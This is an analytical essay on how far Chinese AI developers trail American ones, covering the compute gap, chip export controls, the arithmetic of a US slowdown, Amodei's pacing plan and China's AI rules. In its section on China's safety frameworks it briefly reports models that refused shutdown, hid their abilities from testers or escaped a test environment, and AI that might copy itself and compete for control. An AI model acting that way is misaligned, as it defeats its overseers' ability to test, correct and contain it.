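DeepSeek's own results put V4 about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's estimate for the same model is four times as long. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and developers can train for public benchmarks. CAISI included some benchmarks that developers could not have seen. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, V4 solved 74 percent of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the answer, but it committed to a set of benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup.

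Moonshot also chose favorable tests for K3. scaling01 counts 24 benchmarks that measure vision or work as an agent among the 35 Moonshot published, and none that measure cybersecurity. K3 trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Moonshot left out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* highlights Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and just short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. That is a real achievement in coding, but it is little evidence of K3.1 Pro's ability in other fields.

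Chinese models have been uneven across tasks for some time. In tests by CAISI (2025), an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics competition but solved 56 percent of software engineering tasks, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.

The difference is larger in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choice in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare underlying ability. According to The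 Decoder, the British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Barry reaches a similar figure for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Even broad indexes can contradict one another. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that, at its launch, K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the same company's Progress Index. But *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99 percent. The three rankings are hard to reconcile unless the indexes measure different mixtures of skills. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems, where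 Chinese developers do well, make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by early December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models even on that index.

The choice of index also determines whether China appears to be catching up. If the trends that scaling01 fitted in July continue, Chinese models will pass American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never on Epoch's index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete and puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, and short trends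 like these are a poor basis for prediction.

Many of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only a rough way to compare China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December, was 177 days behind the frontier in Raschka's comparison, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Publishing the parameters also takes time. Moonshot's customers could use K3.1 Pro online 12 days before anyone could download it, and it was only 52 days behind when they first got access.

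Public scores also leave out models that developers have not released. Anthropic's employees had access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than the public one. In July, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty, and thought that these companies' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the gap.

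Some of Chinese developers' progress may have come directly from American models through distillation. This means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is a cheap way to copy its abilities. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced such attempts to Chinese laboratories. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much the attempts helped. Chinese scores on the Intelligence Index have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, although American developers have more chips and data. Distillation could explain this, but so could training aimed at popular benchmarks, or the advantage of knowing which ideas have already worked for others. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cyberattacks. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, so a copier would have less to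 learn from.

Benchmark scores measure what a Chinese model can do, but if distillation matters a lot, they overstate what its developer could have achieved without an American model to copy.

### The gap in computing power

Estimates of the gap in computing power agree more closely, and that gap is much wider. Counting by location, Bogaart and colleagues estimate that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Colin Kahl, in Foreign Affairs, counts by owner and attributes roughly 70 percent to American companies and 10 percent to Chinese ones.

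A major cause of the gap is American export controls, which limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer and less powerful chips than Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by the power of each and find that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch up, because the controls constrain its most important ways of expanding.

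Satellite images show the same shortage. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, and will remain far behind until at least 2028. China has abundant energy for such sites, so chips are the main constraint.

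Chinese developers have made up part of the shortfall with foreign chips. Smugglers bring some into China undeclared, so official trade records are likely to understate how many China has. Developers also rent chips in data centers abroad, which until recently let them use Nvidia's products without importing them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

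At peak speed, 50,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a few weeks. China's rented capacity in 2026 is about twenty times that. It is spread over many sites, companies and uses, and nobody could devote all of it to one model, but a determined Chinese developer could probably find enough chips for one very large run. The developer lacks the capacity to make such runs routinely while also testing hundreds of new ideas and serving millions of customers.

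Having less compute has so far set Chinese developers back less than the raw figures suggest. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025 after an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Grok 4 had scored 147 four months earlier after about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 120 times as much, although the estimate for Grok is speculative. A pause on runs above 10^26 FLOP would not have affected K2 Thinking. Export controls have therefore not stopped Chinese developers from following closely, and may even have led them to train more efficiently. The controls have presumably still held them back, since the same developers would likely have done better with more chips.

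The United States tightened the controls on November 19, 2026, when a rule took effect requiring a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) describes the rule as part of a wider effort by Washington and the American laboratories to block smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at once. An illustration at the top of his article shows the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months.

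According to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot thinks losing all its rented chips would double the time between its major releases to a year or more. If each release still arrived two months behind the frontier, Moonshot's lag just before the next one would grow from about eight months to 14 or more. Smaller updates like K3.1 Pro would reduce that lag. The rule requires licenses for rentals but does not ban them outright, and it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

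### What would China need to overtake during a pause?

Most of these sources measure the lag as the time since American developers reached China's present level. If the Americans stopped training, the relevant measure would be how long Chinese developers needed to close the remaining gap at their own speed. The two can differ because the American frontier has recently moved faster than usual. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found open-weight models four months behind closed ones on average, or eight points on its index. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2. At those speeds, gaining eight points would take six or seven months.

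The delay is longer when measured from a single American model to the Chinese model that matches it. In July, scaling01 predicted that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview about eight and a half months after Mythos Preview's April announcement. That estimate may have been too long. K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index after six and a half months, and Fable 5.1's predecessor had scored about the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. In a pause, Chinese developers would also have to match whatever American companies had trained but not yet released.

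Catching up with the American frontier is also easier than passing it. While a Chinese developer is behind, it can copy methods that it knows will work and distill existing models. To pass the frontier, it would have to find new improvements itself, which takes many experiments, some of them large and most of them failures. The shortage of chips would then hold it back far more than it does now.

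It would not make overtaking impossible. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training, which shows how much a developer can gain without training a new model from scratch. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also repeatedly done more with a given amount of computing power than their American rivals expected, but they did so while behind the leading developers. No benchmark has tested whether Chinese developers could lead with a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and the rule on rented chips may affect the answer more than whether the lag is a month or two longer or shorter.

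## How much could US developers slow down before losing their lead?

American developers could slow down for a while without falling behind. How long they could do so depends on how fast Chinese developers keep moving. Let G be the American lead at the start, counted in months of progress at the Americans' normal pace. Let f be the pace the Americans keep up during the slowdown and r the pace of the Chinese, both as fractions of that normal pace. After T months,

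lead = G − (r − f)T

In a full pause, f is 0. Estimates of the current lead range from about one month to eight. With an illustrative lead of seven months, a six-month pause would leave US developers one month ahead if Chinese developers match the normal US pace (r = 1), and four months ahead if Chinese developers move at half that pace (r = 0.5).

| American policy | Lead left if r = 1 | Lead left if r = 0.5 |
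|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 1 month | 4 months |
| One year at half pace | 1 month | 7 months |
| One-year pause | None; China is 5 months ahead | 1 month |
| Two years at half pace | None; China is 5 months ahead | 7 months |

If US developers lead by G months and make f months of progress per month while Chinese developers make r, the lead runs out after G/(r − f) months, or never if r is no greater than f. Overestimating G could cause US developers to lose their lead. If they believed they were seven months ahead but were really three months ahead, a rival at r = 1 would catch up halfway through a six-month pause.

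### Why months mislead when progress speeds up

The formula assumes steady progress, but progress has recently sped up. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI models now help to build their successors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar acceleration in OpenAI's records of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. In November, METR calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The records cover only one company, and a fall in loss does not translate directly into new abilities. Still, a month of lead probably represents much more progress now than it did in 2024.

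Suppose the US is seven points ahead of China on some scale of capability and both gain one point a month, so China is seven months behind. The US then speeds up to three points a month while China continues at one. Six months later the gap is 19 points, but China is still seven months behind by the usual measure, because the US passed China's current level seven months ago. If the US stopped then, China would need 19 months to catch up at its old pace, but only seven if it also sped up to three points a month on reaching the level where the US had sped up.

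US developers with a seven-month lead could pause for seven months or for 19 before losing it, depending on whether Chinese developers get the same boost from AI. The supply of chips strongly affects that boost, since AI systems doing research and the experiments they run both use computing power.

Faster progress is also a reason not to use up the whole lead early. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, argued that every month of lead would matter for safety once AI began to improve itself rapidly, because rivals in a tight race would abandon caution. A government that used up its lead on a pause in 2026 would have none left for that period.

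### What would slow China down too?

Chinese developers borrow from American ones by reading their papers, building on the models they release and distilling their closed models. If the Americans stopped, there would soon be nothing new to borrow, but China's own research would continue. Suppose half of China's pace comes from its own research and the other half rises and falls with the American pace, so that r = 0.5 + 0.5f. A six-month pause or a year at half pace would then shorten the American lead by three months. With a seven-month lead, the Americans could give up 14 months of progress before China caught up, compared with seven if Chinese research were fully independent.

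That benefit would arrive late, because on the first day of a pause Chinese developers would still have seven months of American work to catch up on, much of it in papers and models they could already get. If they kept up full pace until they had closed half the gap and then dropped to half pace, a six-month pause would leave the US a lead of a little over two months, instead of the four it would have if they slowed to half pace immediately. China's reliance on American work therefore does little to protect the US lead during a short pause.

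Once nothing is left to copy, computing power matters more. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, that might let it do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot run everything in parallel. On that estimate, r is about 0.53 when the two are level, so the American laboratory could cut its pace almost in half without falling behind. If the same relationship between computing power and research speed holds throughout, the American laboratory could limit its research to 57 percent of its computing power, twice what the Chinese laboratory has, and still work about 40 percent faster than the Chinese laboratory.

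Parrack considers a cap on research that lets companies keep selling and using their models. Under a full halt, by contrast, f = 0 and any Chinese research closes the gap. Parrack compares single laboratories, but also addresses the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. Four such Chinese developers pooling their chips would have slightly more computing power than the American one.

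However, the formula leaves out the time lost to racing. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace that avoided some of those setbacks would use up less of the lead.

All of this assumes that China has to develop its models itself. A spy who copied the weights (trained parameters) of the best American model could erase much of the lead overnight, whatever the values of r and f. Parrack thinks the laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state, and that nobody can rely on the American lead until they are. But spies can also steal weights during a race, when the models they take would be better. A slowdown would at least give companies time to improve their security.

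Washington has more control over chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that America's main task was to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. The company partly blames smuggled and rented chips for how close China already is, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

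Tighter chip controls would prolong a US lead much more during a slowdown than during a full pause. If they cut r from 1 to 0.75, a seven-month lead would last about nine months instead of seven under a full pause, and 28 months instead of 14 at half pace.

### Would a pause move research abroad?

A pause could also raise r. Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that halting research in Western countries would drive some of it to countries with looser rules. The least cautious researchers would join laboratories there, some of them remotely. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would train models on hardware outside them. Governments that had not joined the pause would see a chance to leap ahead and encourage investment. Safety researchers in the West could study only models no stronger than GPT-4, so they would learn less about how to control later ones.

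Even so, Belrose assumed that progress outside the pause would be somewhat slower than before, and worried less about the speed of foreign research than about how careless it would be.

Researchers can move abroad more easily than data centers can. Those who left for Chinese laboratories would join developers already short of chips, but a few experienced people could bring unpublished methods, which would help China most when it had nothing left to copy. Moving to a third country with plenty of American chips is a bigger loophole. The November 2026 rule on rented chips covers data centers that supply Chinese companies, so it would not stop a team of Americans from training abroad. Researchers would have less reason to leave under a slowdown than under a halt, since they could still build frontier models at home.

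Amodei agrees with Belrose that a pause made little sense for safety research in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. He compares studying the alignment of those models (whether they reliably do what their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he disagrees with Belrose about the present. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, so researchers would now have plenty to do with extra time.

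If a mutual pause covered every country with enough chips, research could not move elsewhere. Belrose thought such a pause was unlikely and did not want one, fearing that the global authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

### Amodei's plan to slow down within the lead

In January 2026, Amodei still considered a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recounts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he kept that premise and dropped the conclusion. He proposed three steps:

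1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

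He wrote that companies could pace development without halting training. They would take the time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

Bauschard describes a rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, those projects could pull ahead. In the terms used above, (r − f)T must not exceed G. Applying the rule also requires deciding which capability to measure the lead in.

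Amodei also wants to loosen the limit. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers. Each of these measures would lower r.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan depends on measures to slow Chinese developers. He hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. American developers would have to work at half pace for two years to gain one year. With a seven-month lead, they would stay ahead only if Chinese developers averaged less than about 80% of full pace during those two years. To gain two years, American developers would have to work at half pace for four, and the Chinese average would have to stay below about 65%. Chinese developers would therefore have to slow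 down considerably too, willingly or not, and measures to force them may make them less willing. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### From a six-week delay to a global pause

Anthropic's first steps are small. On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".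 An American rival will probably overtake a company that slows down alone before a Chinese one does, which is why Amodei wants the companies to agree on limits.

Delaying one training run by six weeks sets a company back by much less than six weeks, because its other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

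Waiting periods would slow developers more. Amodei proposes a law barring companies, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. If China did not slow down at all, that would use up at least half of a seven-month lead.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. No plausible American lead is that long, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Such a unilateral pause would put a limited part of the lead at risk.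 At r = 1, three months of talks would shorten the lead by three months.

Amodei wrote in his second essay that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. On 6 December, he said he would nevertheless support a pause on one condition, which *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) describes as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. He still opposed a pause by Anthropic or by the American industry alone. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) reports that he judged a global pause very unlikely, and even less likely to last, but worth attempting.

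A verified global pause would remove his worry about authoritarian states, but it would still delay AI's benefits and would not change his belief that careful developers can manage the risk. His willingness to accept one even so suggests that China was the main obstacle for him.

Amodei prefers a combination of national regulation, chip controls, limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards. He thinks these could buy one or two years in an optimistic scenario, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He now says explicitly that the measures would slow other countries too, which they would have to do for US developers to slow down that long without losing their lead.

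### How Americans responded

Two of Amodei's main competitors endorsed the September essay on the day he published it. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic. His accusation is a reason to look closely at who would write the rules, but it does not explain why Anthropic's rivals agreed.

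President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The charge would be fair if the slowdown outlasted the US lead, but Amodei had ruled that out. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", but disagreed with the administration about whether the United States could safely slow down at all.

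Without the government's help, the companies would find it hard to slow down together. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Anton Leicht explains that Washington would have to remove legal barriers to coordination and write the companies' agreement into law so that none could defect. He thought Trump was not interested and Congress was unlikely to act in time. The industry also had no agreed standard for a slower pace. A standard could limit models' capabilities, the computing power used for research, or the share of resources that companies spend on new models. Until the companies choose one, nobody can check the value of f.

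Amodei's second essay briefly answers the China objection. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also asked Congress for three bills to tighten chip controls, and Mowshowitz agrees with him on all of this. The answer is convincing for modest precautions, but whether it holds for a delay of a year or more depends on how well the controls work.

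### What ordinary safety rules would cost

People also use the China objection against safety rules that would let training continue. Scott Alexander estimated the cost of such rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which, among other things, require the largest developers to publish safety policies and protect whistleblowers.

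Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself, which is at most about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent of that cost. He added another 1 percent for future rules, such as requirements for outside audits and checks on where chips are.

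If training costs 2 percent more, a developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If time and computing power trade off smoothly, the added cost would shorten that lead by three to six days. A six-month pause could shorten it by six months.

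He considers a case in which his estimate is ten times too low and ten such rules are adopted. Costs would then double, and the same conversion gives a loss of about four to seven months, as much as a pause. His estimate therefore supports the rules he examined but is little help in predicting the delay from a long series of stricter ones.

Exporting chips would reduce the US lead far more than those rules would. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China, the United States would add only about twice as much. By the same conversion, a drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. Alexander points out that David Sacks, then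 the White House's "AI and crypto czar", strongly opposed safety regulation while working to loosen the chip controls. Anyone whose main concern is the lead over China should have the opposite priorities.

Some safety rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, and the same protection keeps out Chinese spies. The legislation that Amodei now proposes would slow developers more than the rules in Alexander's estimate, because they could not make up for a waiting period by spending another 2 percent on chips.

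## Do China's own AI rules restrain the training of frontier models?

Supporters of a pause sometimes answer the China objection by pointing out that China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. They are right in one respect, since a company in China has to satisfy the regulator before it opens a chatbot to the public, and no American federal law requires anything similar. If Chinese developers already accept this requirement, a pause might be a smaller change for them than Americans suppose.

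But a pause would restrict training, and a company can obey every rule about its public chatbot's output while training the largest model it has the chips to train. The reply therefore depends on whether any Chinese rule applies before a model is released.

### Rules for services offered to the public

Most of these rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC's rules on generated content predate the open letter. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect in January 2023 and cover online services that use AI to create or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Providers must verify users' identities, review inputs and outputs, and label content that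 might mislead people. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also file it with the regulator and assess its security before adding new functions.

On 11 April 2023, less than three weeks after the letter, the CAC published a draft on generative AI that went further (translated into English by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*). The draft made providers responsible for the lawfulness of their training data, required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. No developer of a language model could have guaranteed accuracy. If the CAC had kept and enforced these clauses, they would probably have slowed Chinese developers a good deal, but only as a side effect, since the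 draft set no limit on how capable a model could become.

The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), was milder than the draft. The CAC and six other agencies released it on 13 July, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*, and it took effect on 15 August. The measures require providers only to take "effective measures" to make their training data and output more accurate, and they drop the three-month deadline and the fines in the draft. Regulators can still warn a company, order corrections or suspend its service, and penalties under other laws still apply.

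Article 2, the provision that matters most for a pause, exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could train a model well beyond any now on the market and use it in-house to write code and design its successor, and the measures would not apply until it offered the model to the public. The measures require nothing like the waiting period Amodei wants before companies use a new model to improve later ones.

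Article 7 does mention pre-training, the first stage of training. It requires providers to use lawful data, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis for using personal information, but it does not mention the size of the training run. Zou and Zhang's legal analysis describes the measures as aimed at the risks of public-facing services, particularly the content those services produce.

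### Testing before release

The Interim Measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could sway public opinion, and in practice the CAC applies this to most public chatbots. In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 set out what the assessment should test. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 31 risks range from subverting the socialist system to discrimination and breach of trade secrets. None is a capability threshold of the kind a pause would need, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack unaided.

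The Chinese search company Baidu kept training its model while it waited months for approval to release its chatbot, Ernie Bot. Baidu unveiled the chatbot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after the regulator had approved it. In June, it announced a stronger version of the underlying model.

Since September 2025, labelling rules have required services that generate content to add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata, and platforms to check for them. Enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling as one of the main causes. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC sanctioned Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Both belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest AI developers, so the regulator is evidently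 willing to sanction big companies over content.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the highest-ranking of these texts but requires the least of developers. Its new clause on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety social enterprise, noted in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the clause creates no new legal requirements.

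| Rule | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What it says about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions (2023) | Offering an online service that generates or alters content | CAC, telecoms regulators, police | Keep training data secure |
| Interim Measures (2023) | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | CAC and other agencies, each in its own field | Use lawful data and improve its quality |
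| Labelling measures (2025) | Generating or distributing AI content online | CAC, industry ministry, police, broadcasting regulator | Nothing |
| AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Nothing; it sets tasks for the state | No duty on companies to enforce | The state will support it |

### Does any rule limit training by compute or capability?

No Chinese rule in force restrains the training of frontier models. Ethics review comes closest, because it can apply to a project before there is any product. Since December 2023, rules from the science ministry and other departments have required organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up a review committee, which can reject a project or demand changes. Outside experts must do a second review of some projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety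 or health is at risk. In 2026 the government added ethics review rules specifically for AI, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A strict committee could in principle stop a dangerous training run, but the organisation's own committee usually does the first review, and the 2023 rules set no threshold of compute or general capability above which it must reject a project.

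The documents that discuss catastrophic risk most openly are voluntary. TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first edition did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Framework 2.0, from 2025, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The Carnegie Endowment thought Framework 2.0 might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding law.

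TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* replaced that edition on 14 September 2026. Its preface warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may lose the ability to predict or control where this leads. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. American advocates of a pause cite the same kinds of incident. Yet the framework calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority".

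Framework 3.0 proposes to grade risk by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The intelligence criterion is the closest thing in Chinese policy to a capability threshold, and a later rule could attach a limit on training to it. For now the framework has no legal force, though Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said in an interview that regulators can judge companies against it (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

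Binding laws may follow. In November 2026, an official from China's economic planning agency described plans for laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and for safety standards covering AI from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of press reports, found no text or timetable for these laws or standards. A law on computing power could create the first legal basis for limiting large training runs, but it could equally be about building more data centers.

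California's SB 53 requires more of developers on frontier training, which is what a pause would restrict, than China's rules do, although neither limits training. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it covers some of what they do before release. The largest of them must report to the state on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. China's rules are stricter about which products reach the public and what those products say.

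### What Chinese companies have promised

Some Chinese developers have promised more than the law requires. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was among the first to sign a set of commitments that companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks defining which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level, which amounts to a promise to pause under certain conditions.

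AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which reviewed compliance with the Seoul commitments after the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept them and that compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found no public safety framework from three of the eight companies it assessed. Judging by the company list in the Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the three appear to be DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The five American companies all had one. Publishing a framework does not guarantee restraint, but outsiders cannot tell what would make a developer stop if it has not published one.

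The Chinese companies have also made domestic commitments, first through a state-backed research academy and later through CnAISDA, a body that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. DeepSeek did not join the second round, in 2025.

The most serious Chinese framework for managing frontier risks was published in 2025 by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models on dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and self-replication, and judged that none had crossed a red line. This shows that Chinese researchers can define a capability threshold for stopping and test models against it, but the framework does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

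Company practice has changed somewhat since then. The 2026 headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* include a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and Moonshot's curbs on Kimi's hacking ability.

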